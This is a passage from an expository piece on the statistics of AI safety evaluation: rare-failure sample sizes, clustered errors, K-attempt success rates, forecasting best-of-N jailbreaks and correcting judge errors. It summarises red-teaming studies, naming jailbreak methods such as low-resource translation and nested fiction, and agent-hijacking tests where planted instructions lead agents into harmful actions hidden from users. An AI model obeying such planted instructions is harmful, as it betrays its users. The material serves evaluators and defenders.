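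Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a lower rate, developers would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

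Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli's figures assume that a test takes as long as real operation. They concede that testers can measure very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs and can be run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Chatbots have some of this advantage, because a tester can send them thousands of requests at once. Thirty million short requests are expensive but possible, whereas most testers could not complete thirty million agent runs of several hours each.

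### Arguments that try to avoid the trials

Direct tests cannot support such claims, so developers look for other evidence. Reliability researchers have examined several kinds, each of which has a counterpart in AI safety.

A record of failures found and fixed is limited evidence that a system is reliable, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later fix does less good. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. A model retrained to refuse a jailbreak likewise needs new trials, because any clean trials from before the retraining tested a different model.

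How much an added layer of protection lowers the failure rate depends on whether the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But tests short enough to be practical can't confirm independence at such low rates. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of its output filter also assumes independence. If each fails once in a thousand cases, the combined rate is one in a million only if the requests that make the model fail are no more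 likely than others to make the filter fail.

A good track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose first *n* products all succeeded. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes it is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance of failure. They add that even this is probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

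Their best-known result concerns a single system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. Stronger prior beliefs reduce the amount of testing needed, but at these levels nearly all the confidence has to come from those beliefs. After a thousand hours of testing, an observer can believe that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it beforehand.

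### Getting more from each trial

Testers with access to a language model can avoid part of this problem, in a way that aircraft testers cannot, by reading the probability of each token. They can then measure how close a response came to being harmful, even if the model refused.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of responses needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The tester draws responses from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the modified one. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of responses, estimates the real failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, uses unsafe versions of language models as the modified models. A forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*,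 says the paper's method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. At best, that would cut a test of 300,000 responses to 15,000. If the modified model rarely or never produces an important kind of failure that the real one can produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address differences between prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor. They estimate that factor from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and use it to extrapolate to the larger set.

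In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces a failure once in a million responses, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the logarithm by about two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the next two values are 6.1 and 4.1. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then produce a failure about once in 460 responses, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who drew one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

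Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance, so they could check each forecast against the real maximum. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real maximum. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

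Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. A smaller test sampled responses and counted them as harmful if they contained a keyword. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its responses.

Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but these forecasts are not upper bounds and have no confidence level. They hold only if the pattern continues beyond the data and users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered sets about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular service may handle a million times as many requests as a typical evaluation.

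*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) offers a stricter guarantee for a single prompt. It treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. An algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Because the search can miss harmful responses, the total is a lower bound on the probability of harm. This bound holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence, provided that the judge is right about which responses are harmful. To guide the search, the algorithm uses a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies harmful text. If the pattern is a poor guide, the bound is less useful but still valid.

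In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose weights are public, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 70 short responses, plain sampling found no harmful ones. At a temperature of 1.0, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget, a tree search proved that this probability was at least 0.00004%, or about four in ten million.

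The true probability could be anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of about 100,000. The lower limit refutes a claim that the model fails on this prompt less than once in ten million responses. It can't show that failures are rare, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches, and the upper limit of 5.2% comes from plain sampling. The experiment also judged harm using only a list of keywords, so the search bounded the probability that certain words would appear.

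## Repeated samples and repeated attempts

The sample sizes and intervals calculated so far assume independent trials. Testers who send the same request many times break this assumption, because attempts at the same goal are more alike than attempts at different goals. Testers can repeat requests to measure the one-attempt rate more precisely or to find out what a persistent attacker would achieve. Both uses start from the same table of results but need different calculations.

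Take an invented test with 50 goals and 20 attempts at each. The judge marks 20 of the 1,000 attempts as successes, which gives a one-attempt rate of 2%. Here are two of the many ways in which those successes could fall:

| Pattern | Goals with a success | Successes on each | One-attempt rate | Goals reached within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 2 | 10 of 20 | 2% | 4% |
| Spread out | 20 | 1 of 20 | 2% | 40% |

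### Attempts that share a goal

The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, for both patterns. For the concentrated pattern, this is much too small if the tester wants to generalize to other goals, because every success came from two goals. Another sample of 50 goals might have contained none like them, or four, giving a measured rate of about 0% or 4%.

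Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of trials that have something in common, in this case the goal. If *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score of attempt *i* at goal *c*, *s̄* is the average of all *n* scores and SE is the usual standard error, then

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ꜀ − *s̄*) ).

The added term sums over all pairs of attempts at the same goal. A pair contributes a positive amount when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If attempts at the same goal are unrelated, the contributions roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the usual one. If the attempts always get the same score, each goal counts as a single observation.

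When every goal gets the same number of attempts, the tester can calculate the standard error more simply by taking the standard deviation of the goals' rates and dividing it by the square root of the number of goals. In the concentrated pattern, two rates of 50% and 48 of zero have a standard deviation of 9.9 points, and dividing by √50 gives 1.40 points. Miller's formula gives 1.39, only because it divides by 50 where the simpler method divides by 49.

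The square of the ratio between the two standard errors is called the design effect. Here it is (1.40/0.44)², or about 10, so the 1,000 attempts carry as much information as 100 independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With *m* attempts at every goal, the design effect is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same goal. In the concentrated pattern *ρ* is about 0.47.

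Wilson's interval for 20 successes in 1,000 independent attempts is 1.3% to 3.1%. At the effective sample size of 100, the same rate (2 successes) gives an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. Even the wider interval is rough, because all the evidence about how much goals differ comes from two goals.

In the spread-out pattern, the clustered standard error is only 0.35 points, compared with the usual 0.44, but the difference is due to luck rather than greater precision. If every goal had a true success rate of 2%, twenty successes would land on twenty different goals only about 1.5% of the time, so a cautious tester would keep the larger figure.

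Clustering matters in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88, and on the reading test RACE-H it was 1.10. Dividing a thousand questions by the square of each ratio shows that they gave about as much precision as 110, 280 and 830 independent questions, respectively.

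The variance of a measured rate has two parts, one from differences between goals and one from randomness in the responses, and more attempts at the same goals shrink only the second. Miller gives an example where the success rates of different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two answers per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In the concentrated pattern, unlimited attempts at the same 50 goals would lower the standard error only from 1.40 to about 1.36 points. One attempt at each of 1,000 different goals would lower it to 0.44 without adding responses, but would require writing 950 more goals.

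Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers to each question more consistent. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread of rates, a temperature of zero would turn each question's rate into 0 or 100%. This would triple the variance between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce. The tester would also be measuring the system at a setting that users may never encounter.

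If none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, the clustered formula gives zero, as the usual one does. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% if all 1,000 attempts are independent, and 6% if attempts at the same goal always have the same outcome, since the effective sample size would then be 50. With no successes, the data cannot show which bound is closer to the right one.

### These goals or goals like them

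The appropriate standard error also depends on what the tester wants to claim. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

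The same distinction applies to failure rates. If a tester cares only about the 50 goals on the list, the choice of goals adds no uncertainty, and only the randomness of the responses remains. In the concentrated pattern, that randomness comes entirely from the two goals that succeed half the time:

| Claim | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The one-attempt rate on these 50 goals | 0.32 points |
| The usual formula, with 1,000 independent attempts | 0.44 points |
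| The one-attempt rate on goals like these | 1.40 points |

The usual formula is too pessimistic for the first claim and far too optimistic for the last one.

Keller and colleagues applied their methods to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the ordinary average of question scores and its standard error give intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. In that case, a developer can correctly say that its model did better on the benchmark, but customers can't rely on that result for other questions.

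To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version for failure rates is

ln( *p*ᵢ𝑔 / (1 − *p*ᵢ𝑔) ) = *α* + *β*ᵢ + *r*𝑔, with *r*𝑔 drawn from a normal distribution with variance *σ*².

Here *p*ᵢ𝑔 is the probability that system *i* fails on goal *g*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The constant *α* sets the general level, and *β*ᵢ is how much system *i* departs from it. The term *r*𝑔 makes some goals easier than others for every system. It is called a random effect because the model treats the goals as a random draw and estimates only how widely they vary. The model is called "mixed" because it combines random effects with fixed ones like *β*ᵢ.

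*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) gives an example from outside safety testing. Several language models answered yes-or-no questions about each of 200 research papers, and the analysis included a random effect for each paper because answers about the same paper are related. The analysis found no evidence that four of the models differed from the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical fallacies, the models were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. The first set resembles the concentrated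 pattern for attack goals, and the second resembles the spread-out pattern.

The extra precision depends on stronger assumptions. NIST claims it for well-specified models and says that mixed models offer some ways to check the specification. The normal distribution in the formula above would poorly describe the concentrated pattern, in which two goals succeed half the time and 48 never do. A clustered standard error requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs a fair number of goals to be reliable.

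### Fewer than twenty results

Tests of agents often produce too few results for either approach. A single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *HiBayES*, their framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It combines Bayesian priors with a multilevel model, which groups repeated attempts by task, tasks by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and estimates all these levels at once.

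The estimates gain precision through partial pooling, which draws each group's rate towards the average of related groups, more strongly for groups with less data. For example, suppose that results on other goals suggest a beta prior, Beta(0.2, 9.8), which has an average of 2% and carries as much weight as ten attempts. If a new goal then yields one success in five attempts, the raw rate is 20%, but the pooled estimate is (0.2 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 8%. After 40 successes in 200 attempts, the raw rate would still be 20%, but pooling would lower it only to 19%.

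Pooling keeps a tester from making too much of one lucky attempt, but it can also hide a real weakness. It relies on the goals being alike, so if one goal is much easier to reach than the rest, the pooled estimate of how often it is reached will be too low until enough data have accumulated. Such goals matter most in a safety test, so it is worth publishing the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates.

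Luettgau and colleagues also apply their approach to thresholds. If a developer has decided to worry once a model solves 25% of certain tasks, it should not treat a measured 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming. A Bayesian model gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. With a uniform prior, 5 solved tasks out of 20 give a 57% probability that the true rate exceeds 25%. The developer can decide in advance how high that probability must be before it acts.

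They mainly compare multilevel models with *t*-tests, for which they cite a rule of thumb of 20 to 30 data points per group. They acknowledge that a multilevel model takes more work to specify and requires choosing priors. Their advice to treat two systems as equivalent if their credible intervals overlap completely is doubtful, because small samples give such wide intervals that the overlap may be complete even when the systems differ substantially.

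### The chance of success in *K* attempts

An attacker who can try again is interested in a different quantity, the probability of at least one success. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, then *K* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

This is correct for a single goal. It is tempting to insert the average rate over all goals, but for the invented test that gives the wrong answer. With *p* = 2% and *K* = 20 the formula predicts that an attacker reaches 33% of goals. The real share is 4% in the concentrated pattern and 40% in the spread-out one. For fewer than 20 attempts, a tester can average over all the ways to pick *K* of the 20 recorded attempts:

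| Attempts per goal | Formula with *p* = 2% | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 4.0% | 40.0% |

The correct calculation applies the formula to each goal's own rate and then averages the results:

*K*-attempt rate = (1/*G*) × Σ𝑔 [ 1 − (1 − *p*𝑔)^*K* ],

where *G* is the number of goals. Extra attempts are mostly wasted on a goal that already succeeds half the time, and they achieve nothing on one that cannot succeed. Differences between goals therefore always lower the expected *K*-attempt rate for a given average, provided the attempts are independent. The formula with the average rate is an upper limit on that expected rate, and the spread-out pattern exceeds it only because its successes happened to fall so evenly.

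For the *K*-attempt rate, the sample size is the number of goals. Wilson's interval is 1.1% to 13.5% when 2 of 50 goals are reached, and 28% to 54% when 20 of 50 are reached. Making more attempts at each goal would not narrow these intervals much. It would mainly change what the test measures, since the share of goals reached within 100 attempts is a different quantity from the share reached within 20.

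A table with 20 attempts per goal also cannot show what would happen after 1,000. In the concentrated pattern, 48 goals had no success in a combined 960 attempts. They may be impossible to reach, in which case the attacker would never reach more than 4% of the 50 goals. But the data are also compatible with a success rate of 0.31% per attempt on each of the 48, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts per goal would reach about 96% of all 50 goals.

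A US government test from January 2025 shows the same effect in a real system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied agent hijacking, in which instructions planted in an email, file or website lead an agent to do something its user didn't ask for. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes tests of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to running a hostile program. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

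If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of 25 independent tries would almost certainly have succeeded. An 80% success rate after 25 tries means that, on average, a fifth of the attacks still failed, so their one-attempt rates must have been low. CAISI also reports that success rates differed widely between the five tasks. An average across tasks gives a stolen file the same weight as an unwanted email, and CAISI recommends looking at each task separately because their consequences differ so much.

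### Best of 392 against one

The *K*-attempt formula makes Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreak methods look even weaker. They compared 89% for the best of 392 responses with the new method against 31% for a single response with the other. A request with a one-attempt rate of 1% has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a one-attempt rate of 0.56%, less than one-fiftieth of the other method's 31%, would be enough to produce the reported 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the new method's one-attempt rate at roughly 20%, which is much higher than 0.56%, but nobody could have inferred that from the 89%.

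Their experiment also explains why Huang and colleagues mistakenly concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Higher temperatures left the average one-attempt success rate mostly flat but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. A request whose success rate rises from zero to 2% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries, while one whose rate falls from 80% to 60% will still almost always succeed at least once.

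Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. The older method produces a modified request at each of its 500 steps, so a tester could take 392 of these and count a goal as reached if any of them succeeds. A tester should also check how often repeating the original request would succeed. Researchers often can't reconstruct such comparisons afterwards because they didn't log every attempt.

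### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts at every goal is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER. It assumes that the one-attempt rates of different goals follow a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). Under that assumption, the expected share of goals still unreached after *N* attempts is approximately

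Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*) × *N*^(−*a*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The share shrinks as a power of *N*, and *a* sets the speed. A small *a* means that many goals have rates close to zero, so the remaining goals fall slowly.

The tester first makes *n* attempts at every goal and finds the values of *a* and *b* that best explain the number of successes on each. In the version that performed best, the forecast starts from the measured *n*-attempt rate:

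*N*-attempt rate ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*-attempt rate) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

In an invented example, 100 attempts reach 70% of goals and the fitted *a* is 0.4. Increasing the attempts tenfold multiplies the unreached 30% by 10^(−0.4), or 0.40, which leaves 12% unreached. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the 1,000-attempt rate, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the naive baseline.

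This baseline was better than putting one average rate into the formula because it used each goal's own measured rate. It still underestimated success because it assigned a zero success rate to every goal with no success in 100 attempts. A goal with a true rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. In one combination, the true 1,000-attempt rate was 88%, while the baseline predicted 65% and SABER predicted 89%. In its worst case, SABER predicted 83% when the true rate was 89%.

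The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower one-attempt success rate than another but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other method. A table of one-attempt rates would therefore rank the two incorrectly for an attacker willing to make many attempts.

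The same model can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach 95% of goals. In three cases the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, and the forecasts from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197. These estimates help readers judge whether an attack is practical, since 500 tries per goal may be easy for a criminal with software but too slow for someone typing by hand.

SABER rests on assumptions that a reader should check before relying on a longer forecast. Under a beta distribution no goal has a rate of exactly zero, so the forecast always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase, even if some goals are out of reach. The main experiments extrapolated by a factor of ten, and they don't show that the curve keeps its shape over a factor of a thousand. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge.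 The forecast also treats attempts as independent repetitions, whereas a human attacker learns from each failure.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition for human attackers, who could learn as they went. As in the CAISI test, they tried to hijack agents through material the agents were asked to process. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed at least once and that the models differed sharply.

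The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The published rates use all attempts as the denominator and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every model failed at least once in thousands of attempts per model, so that result is of little use for comparing them. The share of scenarios in which each model failed is more informative. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13, or 35%. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios.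 The successful attacks were instead concentrated in roughly a third of the scenarios, though uneven effort by the participants could account for part of the gap.

The attempts were also far from independent. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and people adapted attacks that had worked on one model for use on others. One participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together covered 21 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about as narrow as the interval for 90,000 independent attempts. It should be much wider for a claim about other attackers and other scenarios, because the competition had only 18 tool-use scenarios and 464 participants in total.

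An attack that succeeds once may not work reliably. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks against the same models, many failed. At least half of the reruns succeeded against the more robust Claude and GPT models, but even there a single success could overstate how often the same attack would work again.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that few real attackers would have. But a criminal might have more than a few weeks. The ranking of the models is better supported than the rates, because the models had randomly assigned false names, similar numbers of people attacked most of them, and their order changed little during the competition.

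### Reporting every variant

Many automatic attacks have settings that the attacker can change, and papers often report only the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish results for all the variants they tried. They want three figures for each attack: the rate of the best variant, the mean over all variants, and what they call union coverage, the share of goals that at least one variant reached. They tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests:

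| Attack | Model | Variants | Best variant | Mean | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| First | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Second | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Second | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 43% |

An attacker who tried all 36 variants of the second attack on Llama-3.1-8B would have reached 43% of the goals, while the best single variant reached 17%. If a paper reports only the 17%, the model looks fairly safe from this attack. A developer who trained the model to resist only the best variant could leave most of the goals in the 43% within reach of the other variants.

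Part of this gap may come from extra attempts rather than differences between the variants. Union coverage over 36 variants allows 36 attempts at each goal, while the rate for the best variant allows one. When responses are random, extra attempts alone raise the figure, as with the best of 392. To show that the variants reach different goals, a tester would have to try the best variant 36 times on each goal as well and compare the two shares of goals reached.

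The mean has a different problem, because it depends on which variants the tester includes. Maple and colleagues measure how unrepresentative the best variant is by dividing the gap between the best and mean success rates by the best rate. This measure is 0.80 for the second attack on Mistral-7B, where most of the 36 variants used settings that rarely worked. Counting only the six variants with the most effective value of one setting raises the mean to 66% and lowers the measure to 0.19, although the attack is the same. The mean is therefore informative only if the variants reflect what attackers would try.

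Some researchers would reply that the best variant is the right one to report, because a competent attacker will use it. Maple and colleagues consider this the most serious counterargument and agree that the best rate should stay in the report, but they object that it leaves out goals that only other variants reach. Listing every variant also lets readers account for luck in the best score. If 36 variants all had a true rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 60% on 100 goals by luck alone. A tester can remove this bias by measuring the winning variant again on new goals.

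Cost is the stronger objection when the variants have not yet been run. Testing 36 variants on 100 goals takes 3,600 responses, which is cheap for short answers from a small model. At $100 a run for agents, the same test would cost $360,000, which would also buy one attempt at each of 3,600 goals or 36 attempts at each of 100 with the best variant. Maple and colleagues ask only for results on the variants that researchers tested, not on every possible combination. For most papers these results already exist, because the researchers had to try several variants to find the best one. Publishing the outcome of every attempt, by goal and variant, adds almost nothing to the cost and lets readers calculate the one-attempt rate, the *K*-attempt rate and a clustered standard error.

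## Errors in judging what counts as a failure

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. But when failures are rare, even a judge that is right 98% of the time can produce a measured failure rate several times the true one.

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it marks as failures. Both are measured against a reference, usually careful human labels, so they mean little until the tester has defined what a failure is.

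Call the true failure rate *a*. A random response is a real failure with probability *a*, and the judge then marks it with probability TPR. It is acceptable with probability 1 − *a*, and the judge then marks it with probability FPR. Adding the two gives the rate that a tester should expect to measure:

measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Suppose a system fails 0.5% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. In 10,000 responses, the expected counts are:

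| | Responses | Marked as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 45 |
| Acceptable responses | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

The measured rate is 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate, and 82% of the responses marked as failures are false alarms. With the same judge, a system that fails half the time would get a measured rate of only 46%. False alarms and missed failures cancel out only when the true rate is about 17%.

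### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for *a*:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5%. The formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to measure how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates, assuming that the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two rates were equal, the judge would flag real failures and acceptable responses equally often, and its verdicts would carry no information. If the rates are close, the small denominator magnifies every error in the other numbers.

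Testers have to estimate the TPR and FPR from a human-labelled sample. Suppose the judge marked 90 of 100 real failures and 10 of 500 acceptable responses as failures. The Wilson interval for the FPR then runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. The measured rate of 2.44% lies inside that range, so all 244 marked responses could be false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. It starts from an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

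[ *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here *m* is the measured rate among *n* judged responses, *n*₀ is the number of acceptable responses in the labelled sample, and *n*₁ is the number of real failures in it. Lee and colleagues also adjust each count slightly to improve coverage in small samples. For the example, the interval depends heavily on what the tester allows for:

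| Treatment of the judge | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| Imperfect, with error rates known exactly | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Imperfect, with error rates estimated from 600 labels | 0% to 1.8% |

The first interval is narrow and excludes the true rate. About 94% of the variance in the last interval comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so labelling more acceptable responses would narrow it, while judging another 10,000 responses would barely help. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would put about 18 acceptable responses in the sample for each real failure.

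In a simulation to check the method, the judge recognised 90% of positive cases and wrongly accepted 30% of negative ones. With 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones, the uncorrected confidence interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### A zero from a judge that misses failures

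A judge that marks zero failures has raised no false alarms, but it may have missed real failures. Suppose the judge never raises false alarms and catches half of all real failures. If the true failure rate is *a*, each trial produces a marked failure with probability 0.5 × *a*. After 0 marked failures in 50 trials, the upper bound on 0.5 × *a* is 5.8%, so the upper bound on *a* is 11.6%. In general, the tester divides the bound by the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it catches.

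The TPR is uncertain too. If "half" means that the judge caught 10 of 20 known failures, the Wilson interval for its TPR starts at 30%. If the TPR were that low, 0 out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 19%.

### One set of attacks, three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters in practice. The study ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers gave each response a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, applied a published rubric called StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal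 zero and any other answer a score between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing it is. Scores above 0.5 counted as successes.

With 50 requests and three models, each attack had 150 chances to succeed:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 (96.0%) | 94 (62.7%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| Nested fictional scenes | 99 (66.0%) | 0 (0%) | 56 (37.3%) |
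| Persuasive rewording | 93 (62.0%) | 10 (6.7%) | 79 (52.7%) |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack puts each request into languages that models have had little training on, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword check counts them as successful attacks even though they give no help with the request.

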